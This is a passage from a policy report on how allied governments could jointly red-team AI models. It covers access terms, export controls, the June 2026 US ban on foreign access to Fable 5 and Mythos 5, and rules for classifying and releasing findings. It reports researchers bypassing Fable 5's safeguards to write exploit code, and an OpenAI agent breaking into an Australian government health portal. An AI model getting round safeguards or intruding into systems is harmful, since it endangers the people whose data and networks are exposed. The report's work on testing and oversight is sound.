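| Reported as done | No joint or coordinated evaluation |

The promises have neither deadlines nor a budget. Coordinated evaluations were still under consideration more than two years after the partnership began, which is also discouraging. The two institutes may have exchanged findings privately, and the governments might not announce a sensitive test. Still, the Five Eyes channels are a useful addition. A civilian institute that finds something dangerous needs a more secure way to tell its counterpart than ordinary email, and Britain and Canada can now use a system that their intelligence agencies already trust.

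### NATO

NATO has become more ambitious about testing AI, but its plans are mostly about facilities and standards. In its 2021 strategy, NATO said military AI should be tested throughout its life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which left open who would do the testing. The 2024 revision calls for the main parts of an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes this as much more detailed and directive than the earlier suggestions.

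The system is to use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. NATO also says in its revised strategy that it needs to know more about which skilled testers, laboratories and certifying bodies exist, that allies must have access to specialised facilities, and that it should then recommend good practice. The published strategy does not mention red-teaming, although allies could use the same laboratories for it.

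According to the NATO Library, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on an AI certification standard in February 2023. Such a standard would help a buyer check that a supplier has followed good practice, but, like acceptance testing, it could not replace a red team.

NATO could nevertheless contribute most by setting standards. Stanley-Lockman suggests that it could specify how robust a system must be for a given operation, a question with no civilian equivalent. It could also require developers to record the conditions their training data covers, such as the light, or whether images show open water or a coast with breaking waves. In the invented case, A would have to disclose that its contractor had trained the ship-recognition model mainly on calm seas, so B's red team would know to start by testing it on rough ones. But she adds that member states find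 it harder to apply NATO standards than to agree on them.

NATO's 32 members are too many to share secret findings. Stanley-Lockman noted in 2021, when there were 30, that consensus was difficult and that smaller groups of allies often cooperated outside the alliance's framework. A small group could still run the tests and send the other members a less dangerous summary instead of the full list. Suppose that A, B and C belong to NATO and find that certain painted decks defeat the ship-recognition model. They could tell the other 29 members only that the model is unreliable on supply ships in low sun. The risk of the patterns leaking would stay at the 6% for three states, and every drone crew would know when to doubt a label.

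### The International Network

The International Network began in 2024 as a link between AI safety institutes, and has since adopted its present name. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists ten founding members: the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. In February 2026 AISI published reflections on a recent meeting, and the title refers to both "international consensus and open questions" on evaluation. The network's members have run joint exercises on civilian models, so they have more practice at comparing AI tests than most defence ministries.

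But they could not pass secret military findings through it, because the network is civilian, does not rest on a defence treaty, and includes some members that are not allies of the others. According to CEPA, an institute can be valuable to AI companies because its government gives it security information that they lack. The institute could not simply share that information with nine counterparts. The network is better suited to agreeing on how to run tests and report results. CEPA warns of a patchwork in which each government demands its own evaluation. A common method would reduce that problem for military testers too, because many of them will use tools first built for civilian models.

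The table summarises the five groups. Its entries on testing capacity are rough judgements because governments rarely publish how many people they employ to attack AI systems.

| Group | Members | Mandate relevant to AI testing | Channels for secrets | Testing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK pair | 2 | Joint tests of civilian models; early work on military AI | Strong | High, though British access depends on American consent |
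| AUKUS | 3 | Trials of military technology | Strong, but with slow clearances | Good for uncrewed vehicles |
| Five Eyes | 5 | Intelligence, cyber security and defence research | The strongest of the five | Uneven |
| NATO | 32 | Standards, certification and access to test centres | Secure, but with many recipients | Large in total, very uneven |
| International Network | 10 at its founding | Civilian evaluation methods | None suitable for military secrets | High in a few institutes |

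### Japan, South Korea, France and Germany

All four are American allies with advanced industries, and none belongs to AUKUS or Five Eyes. France and Germany have an easier route into military testing than the other two. Both are in NATO, and both had test and evaluation agreements with the United States when Stanley-Lockman wrote in 2021. In the 2018 financial year, the United States also began negotiating a shared programme with France, Germany, Italy and Britain. If those talks succeeded, they would provide a ready-made group of five, of which only the United States and Britain are in Five Eyes.

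Japan and South Korea were not on her list of states with test agreements, and she found that Indo-Pacific allies were under-represented in military AI cooperation generally. Both belonged to the AI Partnership for Defense, an informal Pentagon-led forum of 16 countries that also included France, Germany, Israel and Singapore. Its early meetings dealt more with policy, responsible use and staffing than with exchanging data, so it is suitable for meeting possible partners but not for sharing a list of flaws. An owner state that wanted Japanese testers would need to arrange this with Japan directly. This might be well worth the effort if the drones were to fly over the western Pacific, where Japan and South Korea probably know the local shipping better than most NATO navies do.

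On the civilian side, Japan, South Korea and France helped found the International Network. Sources disagree on whether Germany did too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists Germany as a founder, whereas CEPA does not and says Germany set up its institute later. Belfield wrote in September 2024, so he may have been counting governments that had only announced an intention to join.

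France and Germany might also hesitate to join a group in which the United States owns every model. In the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) calls European scepticism about dependence on the United States a "legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry". An American offer to let French engineers attack American software, on American premises and under American rules, would do little to reduce that scepticism. A reciprocal arrangement would have a better chance. France has its own large AI developer, Mistral, so it could be the owner state for one test and a partner state for the next.

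Britain seems to want to belong to both groups. In April 2026 it said it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and Liz Kendall insisted that this would not weaken its relationship with the United States, ARY News reported. British testers could learn from one group and teach the other, but originator control would limit what they could tell the French about flaws they learned of from the Americans.

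### Proposals for an allied testing group

Zelikow and colleagues make the most developed proposal for a new body. They argue that checking companies' products is not enough, because an enemy could train a model on its own data for purposes that no company would consider. Allied governments would therefore have to build and test some models designed to do serious harm, to recognise such work elsewhere and prepare defences. Private companies would do most of the technical work. A public body operating in several countries would act as an intermediary between them and the governments. It would protect the companies' trade secrets and stay separate from regulators, so that companies would have less reason to hide things from its testers.

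Zelikow and colleagues would begin with the American and British institutes and then expand. They say that bringing in the rest of Five Eyes should not be "an automatic reflex", because that partnership grew out of signals intelligence work in the Second World War. They would keep its habits of trust and counter-intelligence, and judge each new member on what the work requires. Beyond this core group, they imagine a wider group of states that supply AI hardware, with Japan and South Korea prominent among them. They also imagine a community of testing institutes that could discuss common safety problems even with China.

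A small core with wider circles around it fits the calculation above rather well, but the choice of members suits military systems less well. Zelikow and colleagues prefer the United States and Britain partly because of where the leading companies, their staff and the main scientists are. Their essay also excludes the armed forces' own use of AI and autonomous weapons. For the invented ship-recognition model, it would matter more which states sail in the same waters and watch the same opponent. The plan also predates the access dispute of 2026, so it does not deal with an American government that hesitates to let even Britain see a new model.

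Belfield goes further, proposing that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. Allies would join partly to get the advanced chips that such training needs. If this worked, no single state would own the models and be able to refuse a test. But he accepts that institutions on this scale may take years or decades to build, and allies already have models in service.

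He does propose starting with a pilot project and letting its results determine how much to invest. This approach would suit joint red-teaming at almost any scale. In the invented case, A could invite only B at first, have both teams separately attack the same version of the ship-recognition model, and count the flaws B found that A had missed. If B found hardly any, A would have little reason to add more general testers, and could invite C only for its navy's knowledge of disguised ships.

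## Getting access to a model that another state controls

If state A invites B to test the ship-recognition model, they still have to agree on what B's testers may do with it. A could let them send in images and read the labels, or give them a complete copy. Access to a commercial frontier model is harder to get, because a foreign tester needs the consent of the company that built it, and the owner state can overrule the company. In June 2026 the United States overruled a company in a single evening and cut off access to a model whose safeguards British testers had helped to check.

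### Levels of access

There are six main kinds of access, and an owner can combine them. The table's examples come from the invented ship-recognition case, except in the row on safeguards, because a model that only identifies ships has no dangerous requests to refuse.

| Access | What testers can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: testers send inputs and read outputs | Mistakes that an outsider could cause, such as a painted deck that makes a frigate look like a ferry | The model's behaviour, and answers that could help someone train an imitation |
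| Queries with safeguards switched off | What a general-purpose model can do if its refusals and filters fail | Dangerous abilities, to anyone who breaks into the testers' accounts |
| Fine-tuning: testers train the model further on their own examples | Whether a little extra training can plant a hidden fault | The testers' examples, if the training runs on the owner's computers |
| Internal activations: the numbers a model calculates while it handles an input | Why it makes a mistake, for instance because it looks at the waves and ignores the hull | Parts of the model's design |
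| Weights | Almost any flaw in the model itself, with no limit on attempts | The whole model, permanently if someone copies it |
| Training data | Gaps and tampering, such as a collection with hardly any wooden boats | Where and how the owner's forces took the pictures |

Testers who have the model's weights can work much faster than those who can only send queries. Suppose testers want to know which parts of an image most affect the model's confidence that a ship is a frigate. With the weights, they can calculate the effect of every pixel in a single pass backwards through the model. With queries alone, the simplest method is to change one pixel, send the image, note the new confidence score and repeat. For example, an image of 200 by 200 grey pixels would take 40,001 queries, including one for the original. If A allowed 10,000 queries a day, that would take about four days, and an attack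 usually repeats the calculation many times. Other methods need fewer queries, and some need only the label, but these are still far slower than working with the weights.

Testers who can only query the model have roughly the same access as an enemy captain, who can paint his ship but can't look inside the drone. However, an enemy who recovered a crashed drone intact might extract the weights from it, so A would be wrong to dismiss a flaw just because B's testers needed the weights to find it.

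For frontier models, a separate decision is whether to test with safeguards on or off. Testing with them on shows how well they work, while turning them off reveals how much harm they prevent. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes two versions of the same underlying model that the company released in June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they identify as harmful. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. AISI tested the hacking abilities of two OpenAI models with safeguards off and published the results in December 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

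Testing also exposes information about the testers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a company did the same with a foreign navy's test queries, its records would show which weaknesses worried that navy. Fine-tuning could be worse because, in the invented case, C might have to load its secret photographs of disguised supply ships onto A's computers.

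### The company's consent

The Indian Express reports that AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements give the government tester pre-deployment access, or permission to examine a model before its release. A company can sign one and still exclude a particular model.

Developers' promises of access can also commit them to less than they appear to. The agreements that Microsoft, Google and xAI made with CAISI and AISI in May 2026 are an example. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" and assess their safeguards. With CAISI, the American body, Microsoft will develop shared methods, datasets and procedures for adversarial tests. With AISI, it will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations.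 Most of this work is research on how to test models. The announcement names no model and sets no minimum period of access, though the agreements themselves may be more specific.

Companies have reasons to agree to government testing. Microsoft points out that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that governments hold. Good results also help companies defend their models. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff. It later added that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But a government tester who depends on a company's goodwill may be reluctant to publish a bad result.

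After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government more than most agreements include: earlier access to both models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of its computing power. Anthropic made these commitments only to the US government, so allies would have to negotiate their own.

The government is the customer for a military model, so it can require access in the contract. In the invented case, A could require its contractor to open the ship-recognition model to testers from B and C. A should include this requirement before signing, because afterwards the contractor could refuse or charge extra.

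### Export control

A company willing to share its model may still need its government's permission. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before an American company sends certain technology abroad. Its "deemed export" rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, this counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

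A locked laboratory like the one for the F-35 would not avoid such a rule. Even if B's engineers worked in a laboratory on A's territory and took nothing home, A might still need to license what they saw. A licence that covered B's citizens would not necessarily cover a member of B's team who was a citizen of a fourth state.

It is much less clear whether sending queries to a model counts as an export. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that neither a brief look at an item nor potential access to its technology is necessarily a release of that technology. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. Handing over the weights probably is a release, according to the Harvard Law Review. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the department had published three advisory opinions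 since 2009 that treated remote use of software as outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to control remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

The best argument for treating queries as an export is that they allow distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. A piece in the Harvard Law Review questions whether this is enough. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. The argument is somewhat stronger for red-teamers than for ordinary users, because red-teamers send far more queries. An agreement could address the risk directly by limiting the number of queries and forbidding anyone to train a model on the answers.

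American law regulates arms separately from civilian and dual-use goods. Since September 2024, an exemption in the arms rules has let approved companies and government bodies in the three AUKUS countries exchange much defence equipment and technical information without a licence for each transfer. Technologies on an excluded list still need one. On 30 May 2026 the three governments promised to widen their licence-free trade, according to The National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). How much this helps joint red-teaming depends on which technologies come off the excluded list. Partners should check a drone, its AI model and the training data separately, because the list could cover only one of them.

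The exemption would not have helped British testers in the dispute over Fable 5 two weeks later. The Commerce Department acted under the rules for dual-use goods and required a licence for every foreign person.

### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release access, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Officials were to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation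 and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

The order does not mention allied governments, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed a licence requirement under older export laws.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including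 Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A red-team finding had prompted the ban. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, replying that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

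The directive made no exception for allies, which mattered more to them than who was right. The ban applied to AISI's British staff as it did to any other foreigners. Mayer Brown reports that a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada asked an American court to strike the directive down. The episode also gives joint red-teamers reason to worry that a serious finding could lead the owner state to shut everyone out just when partners need access to check the repair.

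Lawyers and legislators questioned the ban's legal basis. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in named countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown considers a worldwide ban on that ground unprecedented. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the department to identify every authority it relied on (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the ban and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). If so, American diplomats had no formal opportunity to explain how the ban would affect allies.

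### Trusted partners

Later that month, leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 18 June). The trusted partners that Washington itself named were American.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that his letter removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic said these were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use the model, but a government tester in Paris could not. On the same day another American developer said that,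 at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to foreign organisations in its programme for cyber-defenders.

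In August, the interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support innovation and cyber security. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. The commitment on access is useful because an American minister agreed to it, but the ministers did not define "timely" or mention testing before release, so a company could satisfy the text by selling all five governments a finished model.

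### The request to withhold models from Britain

The clearest test of that promise came within a month, when Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House and Anthropic did not immediately respond, and OpenAI declined to comment.

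AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee in a letter that month that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the later news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has made such a choice itself or is following its government's wishes, so a partner state may not know which of them to persuade.

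A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet De Zoete wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI had worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. Both accounts can be true only if American testers had always gone first, which is possible, but if they had not, the official was presenting a new policy as an old one.

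The British government responded mildly, saying that AISI was still working closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The timing was awkward because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spent that week at the United Nations in New York proposing AISI for a leading role in AI safety.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' account, said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. That month Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement was weak evidence that the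 administration had dropped it.

Better evidence came in December, when AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. The Jakarta Post's report does not make clear whether AISI had the newer model before its release. AISI also planned to run the same test on other companies' models. In the same week, Burnham said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

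By November the administration had renamed the American testing body, CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If allies must wait for American officials to finish a review, a small agency without a permanent head could delay them for a long time, although the intelligence agencies can do some of the work.

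### Control and dependence

The United States has a reasonable case for going first. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever has it first, so a government may want to strengthen its own systems before anyone else can use the model. Foreign testers often need the model with its safeguards off, when it is most dangerous, and each extra institution that holds it adds to the risk of theft. The official quoted by Politico also cited the fact that the developers are "American companies", but this explains only why the United States can impose the delay.

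These reasons justify a short delay better than an open-ended refusal. The administration's executive order allows the government up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a model. If 30 days is enough to protect American systems before a private power company receives the model, it should also be enough before AISI does.

Allies can reply that the harm reaches them whether or not they have tested the model. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026 and opened files there. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. While an ally waits months for a model, it must defend its networks against tools it has not seen. It also cannot warn the United States about flaws that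 American testers have missed.

The June directive made the argument about dependence harder to dismiss. Allies that might have assumed the worst outcome was a slower release now had to plan for suddenly losing access to a model their forces already used. Keeping a second supplier can reduce that risk, but if both suppliers are American, one export rule can cut off both.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, provide a partial fallback. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent examples, performed about as well in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A partner state can download such models and give its testers every kind of access except, usually, the training data, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Testing these models would keep a team in practice, but it would not reveal flaws in the American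 model that the state's forces had bought.

### Terms of an access agreement

An access agreement should commit both the company and the owner state, because a company can't promise to keep a model available if its government can order it to stop. For the government's part, the Commerce Department could list allied testing bodies in an annex like the one to the letter of 26 June, ready to apply whenever it imposes controls on a new model. An official could still remove a name, but only deliberately, whereas in June testers lost access under a ban that made no distinction between allies and enemies.

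The agreement should state a minimum period of access. The executive order sets only a maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days and still comply. Preparation takes longer than the test. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the simulated network for its hardest hacking test, which GPT-6.2 Astra completed in just over five hours. Testers who first hear about a model when their 30 days begin can use only the tests they already have. Testers also need access again later to check that a repair works.

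Advance notice of withdrawal is harder to obtain. No owner state would agree to the year's notice in the US-UK nuclear agreement, because it would then have to keep a model open even if the testers' passwords were stolen. It will insist on a right to suspend access immediately. A partner can still ask for a written reason and a date by which the owner must either restore access or formally end it. It can also ask to finish its work on a frozen copy of the model in the owner's laboratory.

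The agreement must also specify which version of the model will be tested, including its safeguards. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic added a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Test results from early June would have been wrong on both points in July, even though the product had the same name.

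Rights to publish often cause arguments because each side means something different by them. The executive order provides for nondisclosure terms, which are sensible for a method of attack. But a partner state has to be able to warn its own forces, and may owe its parliament some account of what it found. The agreement should separate these uses and set a deadline for the owner's objections, so that the owner can't prevent publication by never replying. It also needs a clause on the testers' own data.

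The table applies these terms to the ship-recognition case. All the periods are invented.

| Term | What A and B might agree |
|---|---|
| Access | Unlimited queries from B's own offices; B's attack programs run on the weights in A's laboratory, and no copy leaves |
| Duration | Twelve months, after 30 days in which only A's team tests the model |
| Version | The model that the drones carry on the first day, which A keeps frozen; a new test whenever the contractor retrains it |
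| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice; A may suspend access at once after a leak, but must explain within 7 days and decide within 30 |
| Results | B may warn its own drone crews immediately; A has 60 days to object to anything B wants to publish |
| B's data | The contractor deletes B's images and queries when the test ends, and may not train on them without permission |

C would need its own agreement or a place in this one, because originator control would otherwise stop B from telling C what B had learned from A. B's reports would also need a release marking, the label that names the states allowed to see a document. C could accept less access than B because it mainly needs to run its pictures of disguised supply ships through the model. It could do that in A's laboratory without fine-tuning the model or seeing its weights.

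B could not force A to keep these promises, and a court would be unlikely to help in a dispute about national security. B would have more influence if A also needed something from it. For example, B could supply new photographs of its wooden fishing boats every three months rather than all at once, and stop if A closed the model to B's testers. Britain has no frontier developer to bargain with, but AISI can offer tests that took months to build and that American companies want to use.

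## Clearing secret test information for release to allies

An access agreement lets B's testers attack the ship-recognition model, but each state still decides who may read its own secrets. The testers' reports will draw on A's training data and C's naval intelligence, so a single page may need consent from two or three governments before anyone else can see it. Governments designed these consent rules to prevent leaks, long before allies used the same AI models, and the rules can stop a warning from reaching an ally who needs it.

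### What a test makes secret

The examples in this table come from the invented ship-recognition case.

| Information | Example | What an enemy would gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose | The drones look mainly for supply ships in one strait | Which ships to hide, and where |
| Training data | A's pictures, with the place and height at which A's drones took them | Where A has flown, and which ships it has rarely photographed |
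| Threat intelligence | C's file on disguised supply ships | What C knows, and perhaps how it found out |
| Attack methods | B's program for generating deceptive deck patterns | A tool to try on other models too |
| List of flaws | Three deck patterns that make the model call a supply ship a ferry | A way past the drones |

The list of flaws can be the most sensitive item because an enemy could use it immediately. An enemy with only the training data would still have to work out what the model had learned badly, and one with only B's program would need a copy of the model to try the patterns on. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for American secrets, includes "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" in one of its eight categories of information that officials may classify.

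Leaking threat intelligence is sometimes worse than leaking a flaw, because it could expose the person who supplied the intelligence. Threat intelligence also stays sensitive for longer, since an informant may be in danger for life, while a flaw stops mattering once engineers have repaired it everywhere. The order lets officials set secrecy to end on a date or when a particular event occurs, so if the United States were the owner state, it could keep a flaw secret until every ally had repaired its drones. If officials can't name an earlier date or event, the usual period is ten years, and they can extend it to 25.

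Commercial models are a less obvious case. The order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so it does not normally cover a flaw that a company finds by itself in its own product, but it can cover one found in a government test. In June 2026, the White House told officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that instruction does not include allies, so AISI might have to ask the US for its findings about a model that AISI had also tested.

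### Compilation

Harmless pieces of information can become secret when combined. Under the American order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the tests for secrecy.

Suppose that B's testers show the invented model 1,000 public photographs of ships and it gets 60 wrong. Each error looks like bad luck on its own, but when a tester sorts the photographs by the height of the sun, 48 of the errors are among the 100 photographs with the lowest sun. The error rate is 48% in low sun and about 1% the rest of the time. An enemy captain who saw the sorted table would know that the model is more likely to get his ship wrong when the sun is low.

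Red-teamers produce such tables constantly, because their job is to find the pattern behind the failures. Their work may therefore become secret partway through, on a computer that nobody has approved for secrets. This is also hard to check for, because a report with 20 findings contains 190 possible pairs, and a reviewer would have to consider whether each pair reveals more together than the two findings do separately. It is usually better to identify and classify the one item that reveals the secret, here the height of the sun, so that the testers can go on sharing the photographs.

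The order also bars officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, conceal an error or restrain competition, which rules out some of the reasons a defence ministry might have for hiding a bad result. If officials seriously doubt that something needs classifying, they should leave it unclassified. But the order presumes that a leak of a foreign government's information would damage national security, so an American reviewer is likely to treat a finding from B more cautiously than the same finding from an American team.

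### Levels that do not match

Each state sorts its secrets into levels by the harm a leak would do. The United States and the United Kingdom each have three levels, but the British ones, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET (UK Government, 2024), do not match the American ones. The first two columns below follow the UK Ministry of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021), and the third adds the American levels.

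| European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | Top Secret |
| SECRET | SECRET | Secret |
| CONFIDENTIAL | No such level; Britain protects it as SECRET | Confidential |
| RESTRICTED | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | No such level; allies' material can get lighter protection than Confidential |

Problems arise when some states have no CONFIDENTIAL level. In the invented case, suppose C sends B a finding marked CONFIDENTIAL. B, which like Britain has no such level, stores it as SECRET and copies it into a SECRET report. C's engineers are cleared only to CONFIDENTIAL, so they cannot read the report that contains their own finding. The UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) warns British officials against this kind of mistake.

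### Agreements, originators and markings

Before two states exchange secrets regularly, they normally sign a general security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's classified information about as well as its own. Britain's agreements are legally binding treaties that cover the whole government and its contractors. Its defence ministry also makes narrower arrangements for defence secrets, often as memorandums of understanding. Because these agreements usually link two states, a group of three needs three agreements to cover every pair, and a group of five needs ten.

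Such an agreement says how to protect a secret but does not oblige anyone to release one. The UK guidance sets five conditions for each release:

- there is a demonstrable business need to provide the information;
- the recipient needs to know it;
- the originator has consented;
- the recipient is able and willing to protect it;
- both sides have agreed on how to do so.

Originator control continues after release, and the recipient may use the information only for the purpose the originator supplied it for. If A gave B a list of flaws so that B could test the ship-recognition model, B could not use the list to improve a rival model of its own. Originator control also covers some material that is not secret. For example, Britain does not pass on or publish an ally's unclassified information unless the originator agrees.

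According to the UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), only a government or an international organisation can be an originator, never a contractor, and only the originator can change a marking. In a joint test, if a company working for B uses A's secret pictures to find a flaw in A's model, both A and B could claim to be the originator. They should settle this in the access agreement.

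A release marking shows where a document may go. Britain puts "UK" before the classification on anything OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher that it sends abroad, and the sender can add conditions for release. American officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level. This makes it much easier to cut a report down for an ally, because the editor does not have to reassess every sentence. Anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings over into the summary, so a reworded finding remains under the same restrictions.

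### The American disclosure process

The United States has a separate procedure for releasing military secrets to foreigners. Its main document is the National Disclosure Policy, known as NDP-1, which contains criteria, limits and arrangements for release, according to the DSCA's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information*. (DSCA is the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales and security cooperation.) In outline, a red-team finding would go through these steps:

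1. The agency that holds the finding shows that sharing it would bring "a clearly defined advantage to the United States", in the words of US Forces Japan's *USFJI 90-301*.
2. An official with disclosure authority checks whether the policy already allows that country to receive this kind of information at this level.
3. If it does not, the agency asks an interagency committee for an exception.
4. Someone confirms that an information-sharing agreement with the country exists.
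5. The foreign government vouches for the individuals who will receive the finding.

The committee and the assurance about individuals appear in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.11* (1992). Under the directive, officials must also avoid giving a false impression that the United States is ready to share its secrets. That is prudent, but it makes a joint test harder to plan. An American team could not safely promise C the results before someone had approved their release, so C might have to commit its best testers without knowing what it would receive in return.

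Intelligence has its own release criteria, set out in *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 403.1* from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. A finding that combines a flaw in a weapon with intelligence about an enemy could therefore need two approvals. If the intelligence only explains why the testers tried a particular attack, they should leave it out.

### NATO's rules and clearances for people

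NATO has a common security policy, so its 32 members don't have to rely only on separate agreements with one another. To read a NATO secret, an American needs a suitable clearance, a briefing on NATO's rules and a reason to know the information. According to the Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing*, people from outside the alliance need the originator's approval, which they get through a NATO committee. Australia belongs to AUKUS but not to NATO, so if British and American testers used NATO secrets in a joint report, they might need NATO's permission to show it to their Australian colleagues.

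States mostly recognise one another's clearances instead of vetting one another's citizens. In Britain, a Security Check gives access to allied information up to SECRET, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting covers TOP SECRET. Non-British nationals usually need an ally's written approval to see its CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET material. British dual nationals normally do not need this approval if they have no conflict of loyalty.

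Neither Britain nor the United States clears people just in case they are needed. Britain rejects speculative requests for vetting, and under the White House's order, American agencies must establish a need for access before they begin vetting. These rules save money and limit the number of people who know secrets. But under such rules, B could not vet twenty extra testers in the hope that A would invite them, so a joint team that wants cleared people ready for the next model needs a permanent project to justify their clearances.

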